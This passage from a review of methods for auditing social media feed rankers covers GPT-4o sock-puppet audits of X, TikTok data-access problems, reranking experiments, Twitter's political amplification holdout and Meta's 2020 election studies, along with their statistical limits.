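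An average near zero can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If looking older raises left-leaning content by 3 points for one persona and lowers it by 3 for another, the average is zero even though X changed both feeds. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each persona's effects separately. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For all six outcomes, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that every effect on the outcome was zero.

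The count of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks. All three comparisons for a persona use the same baseline group, which had about 15 accounts after the losses, so one unusual baseline group can produce several apparent effects. The outcomes also overlap, since a right-leaning post also counts as political. The joint tests are better evidence, but the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

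One persona's location changed from California to California, and the researchers matched internet addresses to states, not cities. The two groups should therefore have looked the same to X, so any gap between them shows how much such small groups differ by chance. The study doesn't appear to use this comparison as a check.

### Do GPT-4o's own biases cancel out?

GPT-4o doesn't behave like a typical social media user. It opened the replies to 57.1% of posts, liked 5.8%, and followed only 13 accounts in 243,259 decisions. By comparison, the Twitter volunteers in *Auditing the audits* liked about 0.5% of the posts they saw. Morosini and colleagues argue that any additive bias cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona.

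Suppose 4% of posts in X's chronological feed are toxic. The ranked feed would show 4.5% to a real person, but it shows 6% to the agent because the agent keeps opening arguments. Declaring an older age adds 0.2 points for either of them. The agent therefore overstates how much the ranking amplifies toxic posts (2 points instead of 0.5), but it measures the effect of declared age correctly.

| | Real person | Agent |
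|---|---|---|
| Toxic share, younger profile | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Toxic share, older profile | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Effect of age | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Amplification ratio, younger profile | 1.13 | 1.5 |

The agent's habits cancel out when measuring the age effect, but not when measuring the amplification ratio. Comparing one account's ranked and chronological feeds doesn't remove their influence, because the ranked feed responds to everything the agent opens or likes, while the chronological feed changes only when the agent follows someone. Morosini and colleagues concede that GPT-4o's habits may affect the level of amplification.

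Even the estimated age effect, which is valid for accounts that behave like GPT-4o, carries over to people only if age adds the same amount however the account behaves. The study's results make that doubtful, since its main finding about age, gender and location was that their effects depend on the persona. If age affects X's feed differently for a progressive and a conservative, it may also affect the feed differently for a person and for GPT-4o playing that person.

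The habit of opening replies would probably inflate the figures for toxic and polarizing posts if X treats it as a sign of interest. It could also explain part of the gap between left and right if GPT-4o opened more hostile threads when playing a progressive. But on the accounts' first day, amplification was already 37.9% for toxic posts and 29.8% for right-leaning ones, close to or above the figures for the whole period, so weeks of odd behaviour did not cause it. A ranker can still learn a lot within a day, though. Running the same personas with a second model, or with actions copied from real users, would show how much of the result depends on GPT-4o.

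### Blocked accounts and lost signals

Making puppets more active doesn't help if the platform blocks them or doesn't respond to what they do. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect that the proxy servers meant to place each account in a chosen country caused the bans, because some servers were not in the country the supplier had stated. A wrong location can also spoil an audit without any ban, since location strongly affects what TikTok shows.

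Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. Likes made by a puppet in a web browser may therefore never reach the ranker, in which case the audit would understate the effect of liking. Earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, whereas this one found that watching did. The missing records make it hard to tell whether TikTok had changed. Requesting the records is a simple check that every audit of this kind could include.

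Auditors now work to avoid detection. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) rented 100 residential internet addresses, checked that the browser did not reveal its true location, and tested its settings against several bot detectors. Operators of fake accounts use much the same techniques, so a platform has reason to block both them and auditors.

In the audit of X, 32% of the planned accounts with a changed location never ran, compared with 22% of the baseline accounts. That difference may be due to chance. Morosini and colleagues argue that losses at sign-up can't bias their results because accounts with the same persona are interchangeable. That argument holds unless X's sign-up check selects for something that affects the feed, such as the reputation of an IP address. The accounts that ran spent similar amounts of time online in all four groups.

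### Legal risk and the limits of realism

Most platforms' terms of service forbid sock puppets, according to Meßmer and Degeling. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits researchers to break these terms if they are studying systemic risks. That article gives researchers access to publicly accessible data and does not mention fake accounts, so a court might disagree. In the United States, Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and rely on the ruling in Sandvig v. Barr, which they read as allowing researchers to break terms of service. But the case concerned criminal liability under a federal anti-hacking law, so a platform could still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

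Auditors can face legal trouble for using unrealistic accounts. In November 2023, X sued the watchdog group Media Matters over a report that showed advertisements beside extremist posts. X alleged that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, and had refreshed the feed until such pairings appeared. Auditors can better answer such a charge if they can show that their puppets follow accounts and scroll as real users do.

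Ethical concerns limit how realistic sock puppets can be, however well they are engineered. Every like a puppet gives changes a count that real users see. Mosnar and colleagues ran as few accounts as they could, concentrated on popular videos where an extra view hardly matters, and afterwards reversed the actions that could be reversed. The agents on X never posted or replied. Morosini and colleagues expect that letting them do so would trigger deeper personalization, but it would also involve fake users in real people's arguments and would need much stricter ethical review. Puppet audits of X may therefore miss what it shows to people who post and reply rather than just read and click.

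## What do independent experiments with real users add?

Real users have the long histories that sock puppets lack, and many of them post as well as read. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 53% of participants said they posted at least once a week. Outside researchers can reorder these users' feeds in the browser, collect records they donate, or pay them to change a feed setting. Researchers can randomly assign users to a feed order or a setting, but donated records can only describe what the platform showed.

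### Paying people to switch feeds

Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person, with equal odds, to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one, in August or September.

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one that switched the ranker off for some ranked-feed users and one that switched it on for some chronological-feed users. The other users in each group kept their existing feed.

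To find out what the feeds contained, the researchers offered extra money for running a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds. The extension had 784 users at the start and 599 at the end. A language model, Meta's Llama 3, then labelled the posts and accounts.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
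| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

On X, ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. Someone who looked only at the ranked feeds would therefore wrongly conclude that X favoured the left. Ranking's largest effect was to cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half.

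Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

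### Why did switching the ranker off change so little?

Switching the ranker on moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off experiment had 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the switch-on experiment, and was large enough that it would very probably have detected a 0.12 move back to the left.

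Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the ranker on began following more conservative activists. Those who switched it off had been using it for some time and kept following the same accounts, so they continued to get those accounts' posts, only in a different order. An experiment that only switches a ranker off can therefore miss influence the ranker had years earlier.

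The two groups may also have differed from the start, since people had to deliberately choose the chronological feed. Those who had chosen it were more likely to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Randomly assigning feeds to people who have just joined X would help separate the two explanations.

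### Putting a language model between X and the reader

With a platform's own feed settings, researchers can compare only the feeds that the platform offers. To test other orders, they can use a browser extension that intercepts posts before the browser displays them and sends them to the researchers' server. The server scores and reorders the posts, and the browser displays them in the new order.

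Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. (Science published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) Their system first picked out posts about politics or social issues. A language model then checked each post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. For example, a post would count if it called the other party's voters traitors, rejected any compromise with them, excused attacks on them and urged officials to ignore an election result.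 Before the researchers changed the feeds, about 10.6% of the posts people saw were hostile.

The study ran two ten-day experiments in parallel, leaving the feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. In the other, it added hostile posts to half of the feeds, taking them from other participants' feeds and matching them to the reader's politics. The control groups kept X's own order, with the same delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

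| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with three years or more of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and people who saw more reported more of both. Those differences had disappeared by the final survey.

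Demoting hostile posts and inserting them had effects of similar size, although demotion changed the feed much more. It cut hostile posts from roughly 11% of the feed to 1%, while insertion raised their share to only about 13%. The inserted posts may have had more influence because they always took the reader's side, but the uncertainty intervals are so wide that the difference could also be chance.

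*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The effect is small, but a platform could sustain it by keeping the new ranking.

### Does the order matter if nobody intended it?

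The experiment on X shows that changing which posts people see can change their feelings towards the other party. Academics chose the new order of posts, and the rest of X stayed the same, so the effect didn't depend on the platform's motive. A ranker that promoted hostile posts by accident could have the same effect as one designed to promote them.

But the experiment does not show that X amplifies hostile posts, because its control group saw X's ranked feed and the study had no chronological feed or pool of posts to serve as a baseline. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that X probably amplifies such posts already, because political posts get more engagement than others. Their data support only part of this argument, since hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts. A ranker that optimises for engagement might therefore promote political posts without promoting hostile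 ones more than the rest. The 2023 experiment also found that X's ranked feed had no effect on affective polarization compared with the chronological one. Both results could be right if X's two feeds differed less in how many hostile posts they showed than the feeds the academics created.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide, also explains a technical limit of reordering. An extension receives only the posts that the platform has already selected. It can easily demote those posts, but it can't promote one that the platform held back. If X's ranker rejected nearly all posts about a strike, the extension would have almost none to move up, and the researchers might not notice that any were missing. Researchers can insert posts from elsewhere, as the experiment on X did, but then they are testing more than the order.

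These experiments depend on accurate labels as much as other audits do. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* left photos and videos that had no text in place because its rankers could not score them. It also dropped a classifier for sexually explicit material from one ranker after the classifier flagged too many constructive posts. An auditor using this method for sexual content would need a better classifier that can also read images.

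*Outer Limits* (2026), which describes a way to control what people see on Reddit, points out that participants in a reordering experiment all see different posts, whose wording the researchers don't control. This is a drawback for a psychologist who wants to test one message, but mostly an advantage for an auditor, because the platform's real users also see different posts.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that randomised trials on individuals are poorly suited to studying outcomes that belong to a whole society, such as polarization. This objection applies to every experiment that changes a few thousand feeds on a platform with millions of users. If X demoted hostile posts for everybody, politicians and commentators might write fewer of them, and people would also meet friends whose feeds had changed.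 *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that these effects would make the benefits larger, but its design couldn't measure them.

### What donated records contain

Data donation is the main option on platforms where researchers can't switch off the ranker or easily change the feed. TikTok lets users get a history of the videos they have watched. More than 1,100 volunteers gave The Washington Post six months of these histories, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The records identified the videos but did not include how long people watched or when they pressed "Not Interested". The reporters had to look up details of 14.8 million videos separately. This could be especially hard for sexual and manipulative videos, which the platform may have removed by then.

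The histories still show patterns over time that a short puppet audit would miss. A Post analysis of nearly 900 users, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found that mental health videos were "stickier" than videos on many other subjects, including politics. Users who watched one were shown more, and these were harder to get rid of. Without viewing times, though, it is hard to tell whether TikTok favours the subject or people watch these videos for longer.

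The same difficulty affects findings about politics. In donated data described in NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?*, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that collected the data, said one of the "big questions" is how much of such gaps comes from algorithms and how much from what people want.

A viewing history also omits the candidate posts that the ranker did not select. If 5% of a donor's videos are political, the ranker may have raised or lowered that share, depending on what share of the candidates was political.

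*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) has the reverse problem. Its donors revealed which public pages and groups they followed, so the researchers could collect everything those sources posted, but they could not see which posts Facebook's ranker had put in anyone's feed. An audit of amplification needs both the posts available to users and the posts the ranker showed them, and *Whose Values?* (2025) came close to providing both for X. In May 2024, its browser extension collected the ranked and Following feeds of 281 users at the same time, a total of 265,442 posts. The study examined the values expressed in these posts, but it collected both feeds partly so that later work could measure amplification.

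### Who volunteers?

People who donate their data can differ greatly from a platform's other users. When German news organisations and researchers asked TikTok users for their histories, 681 people responded. Stuttgarter Zeitung reports that they were mostly well-educated women in their twenties, that very few lived in East Germany, and that about 80% voted for the Greens or the Left Party. Such a sample can show in detail what left-wing users see, but not whether TikTok treats the left and the right differently.

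Researchers can correct for smaller gaps by giving some participants more weight. *Whose Values?* recruited 92 people aged 55 and over, 17 short of its target, so it increased the weight of their posts by 18.4%. This works if the missing people's feeds resemble those of the people who took part. Weighting cannot reconstruct the feeds of a group that hardly took part.

Random assignment makes volunteer bias less serious because the volunteers in one group resemble those in the other. The estimated effect is valid for people like them but may not hold for everybody. In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The results therefore don't apply to users who see almost no politics.

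### Costs, dropouts and phones

| Experiment | People at the start | People in the final survey | Length | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 6,043 completed the first survey | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Payments of up to $10 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,662 enrolled | 1,256 | 10 days | Payments of $20.50 |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | 17,095 installed the extension | 3,739 | 6 months | $60 to $65, including recruitment |

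Paying participants is only part of the expense. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* put the project's cost at almost a million dollars, including more than $400,000 for software. The team had budgeted $20 per person for recruitment through advertisements, but the actual cost during the election campaign was $50 to $90. It turned to market research companies instead, and about 30 of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey became participants.

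Dropouts can bias the comparison if one group loses more people, or different kinds of people, than the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found no sign of this. In the 2023 experiment, people who had to change their feed setting were slightly more likely to leave than those who did not (22.7% compared with 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts did not explain them.

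Browser extensions also miss most of what people see, because most social media use happens on phones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* recruited people who spent at least 30% of their social media time on a desktop computer. Someone at that minimum would have seen the platforms' usual order 70% of the time, so the experiment probably understates the effect its rankers could have. Changing a feed setting also works on phones, but Gauthier and colleagues still relied on a desktop extension to record the posts. *Compass* (2026), an extension that changes short-video feeds, is also limited to desktops. Its designers expect that similar tools could work on phones through accessibility interfaces, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team has made a trial version for Android.

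### When the platform changes the feed

The 2023 experiment would be harder to repeat now that Grok ranks X's Following tab by default. Participants would have to find the chronological option and keep using it. In February 2026, a writer for PiunikaWeb (2026) couldn't find that option on an Android phone, even after updating the app.

Extensions depend on the platform too, because they have to recognise posts in the data that the website receives and can stop working if the format of that data changes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* lost reliable counts of the Facebook posts people viewed before September 2024 because of a fault in its own software, not a format change.

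A platform can also make a sound result out of date by changing its ranker. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes this risk. None of the three experiments tested Phoenix.

Researchers have more control on open platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside researchers can run their own feeds, apps and moderation services on Bluesky and assign real users to different versions. The researchers don't need the company's cooperation or an extension that intercepts its data. Such an experiment can show how people respond to a particular kind of ranking, but not whether X or TikTok ranks posts that way.

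## What can holdout experiments run by platforms show?

A platform that keeps a random holdout of its users off the ranker doesn't need sock puppets or browser extensions, and it can study people on phones as well as desktop computers. It also logs the posts that appear on each screen, so it doesn't have to rely on participants to report which feed they used.

Users are assigned to groups at random, so large groups start out nearly identical, even in traits nobody measured. A later difference between their feeds almost certainly comes from the ranker. No other method in this field isolates the ranker's effect as well, but the effect it measures is narrower than most people assume.

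### Which comparison a holdout makes

Let Y be an outcome for one user, such as whether they see a party's posts. Y depends on the user's own feed and on the feeds of everyone else. A small holdout from a ranked feed estimates

E[Y | own feed ranked, others ranked] − E[Y | own feed chronological, others ranked]

where E is the average. Arguments about what rankers do to society are usually about a different quantity:

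E[Y | own feed ranked, others ranked] − E[Y | own feed chronological, others chronological]

Held-out users still follow people with ranked feeds, who repost what the ranker showed them. This effect of ranking on the held-out group is called spillover. Suppose a party's posts would reach 100,000 people in a group if nobody on the platform had a ranked feed, and reach 200,000 in an equally large group with ranked feeds. If reposts by ranked users raise the held-out group's figure to 125,000, the holdout shows a 60% increase, although ranking the whole platform increased the party's reach by 100%.

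The result of a long holdout also includes the effects of how people respond to their feeds. Someone who has used a ranked feed for four years has probably followed different accounts from someone who never had one. The result therefore doesn't fit Stray and colleagues' definition of amplification, which holds user behaviour constant. It is a better measure of the ranker's total influence on a person's feed than of how the ranker would score two posts today.

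### Twitter's holdout

From June 2016, Twitter kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed instead of its new ranked one. It chose another 4% with the ranked feed as a comparison group, and assigned new accounts to the two groups in the same way. By 2020 the groups together had about 9.3 million daily users. Twitter created the holdout to improve its product and did not ask these users for consent, so comparing them avoids the volunteer bias of experiments that recruit people.

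*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, which the journal PNAS published in 2022, counts a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. It then calculates, for each day,

amplification = [(R + 1) ÷ (4C + 4) − 1] × 100%

R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one post from a given set, such as all posts by one party's legislators, and C is the same number for the chronological group. Multiplying by 4 corrects for the difference in group size, and the added constants prevent division by zero when C is zero. If a party's posts reach 80,000 people in the ranked group and 10,000 in the chronological group, the formula gives 80,001 ÷ 40,004 − 1, or about 100%, which corresponds to an amplification ratio of 2. The measure counts people, so someone who sees fifty of the party's posts in a day counts the same as someone who sees one.

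The researchers applied the formula to 3,634 national legislators' accounts, using data from April to August 2020. They compared the largest mainstream left-wing and right-wing parties in each of seven countries. The right-wing party was amplified significantly more in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada. The difference was not significant in Germany. The gaps were widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

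Being in government didn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. The ranker generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that rankers favor the extremes.

The results for individual politicians look contradictory. Amplification was as high as 400% for some and below zero for others, but Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's amplification and party. The explanation may be that a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. In this invented example, each party has two politicians, and the ranked and chronological groups are the same size.

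| | Left-wing party | Right-wing party |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of each politician, chronological feed | 100 | 100 |
| Reach of each politician, ranked feed | 200 | 200 |
| Reach of the party, chronological feed (separate audiences) | 200 | 200 |
| Reach of the party, ranked feed | 200 (same audience) | 400 (separate audiences) |
| Amplification of each politician | 100% | 100% |
| Amplification of the party | 0% | 100% |

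In this example, the ranker doubles every politician's reach, but only the right-wing party reaches more people overall. So the real study's result for parties doesn't mean that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

Its results for American news outlets depended on which company had rated the outlets' bias. Under AllSides' ratings, the ranker amplified articles from the partisan right slightly more than those from the partisan left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the main difference was that the partisan left had unusually low amplification, at 10.5%.

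### Why the cause stayed unknown

Twitter randomly assigned readers to feeds, but, as in the TikTok audit, nobody could randomly assign posts to parties. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ranker responded to a party's politics or to something else about its posts, such as their style or how often followers replied. Huszár and colleagues suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain the result, but did not test this.

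Each user in the experiment also got either both the new order and the added out-of-network posts or neither, so the experiment couldn't show which of them produced the skew. A platform could find out by withholding one component at a time from some users, which would be particularly useful for a language-model ranker.

Twitter gave held-out users the same kinds of search results, trending topics and account suggestions as other users, so comparing the two groups could have failed to reveal a political slant in those features. People in the ranked group could also switch to the chronological feed and still count as ranked, which would tend to shrink the measured difference. Huszár and colleagues expect that spillover shrank it too.

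Twitter kept changing its ranker during these years, partly on the basis of this experiment, and X has since replaced it with Phoenix. The study is still the best evidence that a ranker trained on engagement can produce a political skew across many countries, but it only covers Twitter's ranker as it was in 2020.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Twitter's study measured only what people saw. During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics also measured what people thought. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they recruited participants in August 2020 through invitations at the top of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Those who agreed could complete five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let researchers track some of what they did elsewhere online.

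From 24 September to 23 December, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of participants a chronological feed and left the others on the ranked one. Their 2023 paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, reports that the chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms. The content of the group's feeds also changed. The table converts the figures in CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* into amplification ratios for the ranked feed.

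| Content | Average share of feed | Change on moving to the chronological feed | Amplification ratio of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 0.59 |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 0.82 |
| Uncivil posts, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.75 |

Facebook's ranker thus reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources but amplified incivility. Someone defending or attacking the ranker could accurately quote whichever row supported their case. The ratios compare shares of the posts people saw, not total numbers of posts. If people on the chronological feed saw a quarter fewer posts because they spent less time there, the number of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources would have risen by only about 27%.

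Despite these changes, the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization over political issues, hostility between the parties, political knowledge or the study's other main attitude measures. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranker but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Its 23,377 participants saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or political advertisements and also found little effect on attitudes. In the Science editorial *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) note that the chronological-feed result surprised many people who thought Facebook had contributed to political division.

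The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested only a move away from the ranked feed. Its null result is good evidence that three months on a chronological feed doesn't undo beliefs people already hold, but much weaker evidence that years of ranking had no effect on those beliefs. The result is less surprising given the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which switching the ranker on shifted attitudes but switching it off did not.

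### The emergency changes of November 2020

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the finding about untrustworthy sources. Around the election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranker to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's ranked group therefore received a different ranker partway through. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, so readers could conclude that Facebook's usual ranker limited misinformation as well as the emergency version did.

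Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of those views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined, and a second set of trustworthiness ratings gave similar results. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so a shift in what people posted or looked for could explain part of the fall. But if election misinformation surged in November, Meta's changes to the feed may have cut the share by more than 24%.

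In the original experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. To estimate roughly how much the emergency changes contributed, suppose they began on 3 November, covering 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and cut the untrustworthy share by 24% in the ranked feed only. Averaged over the whole experiment, that is a cut of about 13%. Without it, the ranked feed's share would have been 0.59 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.68, of the chronological feed's, so the usual ranker would have reduced the share by 32% rather than 41%. To account for the entire gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by about 73% during those 51 days.

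These figures are only a rough guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact dates of most of the changes are not public. But they suggest that the ranker would have had some benefit without the emergency changes, and that those changes made the benefit look larger.

The original researchers replied that their results always referred to the ranker Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions stand. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers shouldn't apply the results to rankers used outside the study period. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told Science's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the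 project's appointed independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and preventing election misinformation was a sufficient reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues identify a weakness in such experiments, which is that platforms don't have to register changes to their rankers in the way that researchers register their plans before an experiment begins. A company that knows what a study will measure could improve its ranker during the study and change it back afterwards.

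### The company's control over the experiment

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* cites the risk of lawsuits and the need to protect advertising revenue as outside pressures that discourage platforms from running some experiments and sharing the results.

Twitter's study shows how this can work even when nobody interferes. Its researchers chose their own hypotheses and originally planned to examine abusive posts and misinformation as well as politics. In June 2020 they gave priority to politics because better outside data was available to label it. This was reasonable, but it left the question about abusive posts unanswered in the published study. To publish, the researchers needed approval from Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams. None of these teams asked for changes, and the researchers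 knew of no paper Twitter had ever blocked. Still, the company could have refused, and outsiders can't know what other employees decided not to study.

The academics in the 2020 Meta project had stronger protection. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project, explains that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the text and publication. Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data. Meta also wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, which the academics reviewed. The academics could therefore publish a result that embarrassed Meta, but they depended on Meta for the measurements behind it.

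Wagner called this arrangement "independence by permission". University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) uses the phrase again in criticising a more recent study, 12 of whose 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. The critique also shows how quickly company experiments go out of date. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the study's researchers acknowledge that the intervention they tested is no longer possible there.

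### Posts written for the ranker

Spillover would remain a problem even with better governance, and it also affects what people write. If politicians learn that angry posts reach more people on a ranked platform, they will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Both groups then see more angry posts, so the difference between the groups does not measure any of that increase.

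Milli and colleagues object that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not measure how ranking changes the posts people produce. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that the effect of audience feedback on people who produce posts is by far the largest effect of social media. If he is right, experiments that measure only the effects on readers miss the largest one. He bases his argument on a model of supply and demand, not a measurement, so the size of the effect is still unknown. A platform could test his claim by assigning whole communities or countries to different rankers, but it would have far fewer units to compare than if it assigned individuals.

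### Slow effects and small groups

Huszár and colleagues used a holdout that had run for about four years, but measured only exposure. The Facebook and Instagram experiment measured attitudes, but it lasted three months and took place during a presidential campaign, when many people had already made up their minds. No published holdout appears to have followed people's political attitudes for several years.

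An average can also conceal a large effect on a few people. Suppose a ranker makes 1% of users much more hostile to the other party, by half a standard deviation, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average rises by only 0.005 standard deviations. With the usual 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group to detect this is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.005² ≈ 630,000

A platform has enough users for such a test, but it would have to survey well over a million of them, whereas the experiment on like-minded sources had 23,377 participants in total. The example is plausible because exposure to false and inflammatory content tends to be concentrated among a small number of people who seek it out. Researchers can look for an effect in such a group directly if they identify it before the experiment and recruit enough of its members.

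### Proposals for permanent holdouts

Requiring platforms to run holdouts continuously and publish the results would reduce some of these problems. The best-developed proposal is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by researchers, technologists and policy experts. It recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent third party audit them. It also recommends measuring and disclosing harm to at-risk groups, which averages can hide.

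In November 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute turned the proposal into a draft law for US states, the *Better Feeds Model Bill*. A platform would have to maintain at least one holdout group and test every change to its ranker's design against it. Each year it would have to publish the results for the holdout group and for its other users. It would also have to pay for an annual audit and give the auditor full access to the information and operations needed to check the figures. For each violation, users could claim the greater of $5,000 or their actual damages.

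A permanent holdout would make it harder for a company to choose convenient dates. Twitter kept its holdout group off the ranked feed altogether, whereas the model bill would exempt people only from changes to the ranker, for at least a year. Suppose a ranker has an amplification ratio of 1.5 for partisan posts in January. If a redesign raises the ratio to 1.8, comparing the holdout group with other users will reveal the increase. If the ratio stays at 1.5, the two groups will look the same, and the published results won't show that the ranker amplifies partisan posts. To measure that amplification, an auditor would need a second holdout group with a chronological feed.

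The required results may not cover amplification. The bill requires platforms to report "long-term user value metrics", meaning measures of whether the feed gives people what they say they want on reflection. The platform would choose these metrics, and it could apparently comply without reporting how many political, sexual or manipulative posts each group saw. The bill's section on holdouts omits the report's demand to measure harm to at-risk groups. Outside researchers would get only the combined figures, and the bill gives them no right to propose a test.

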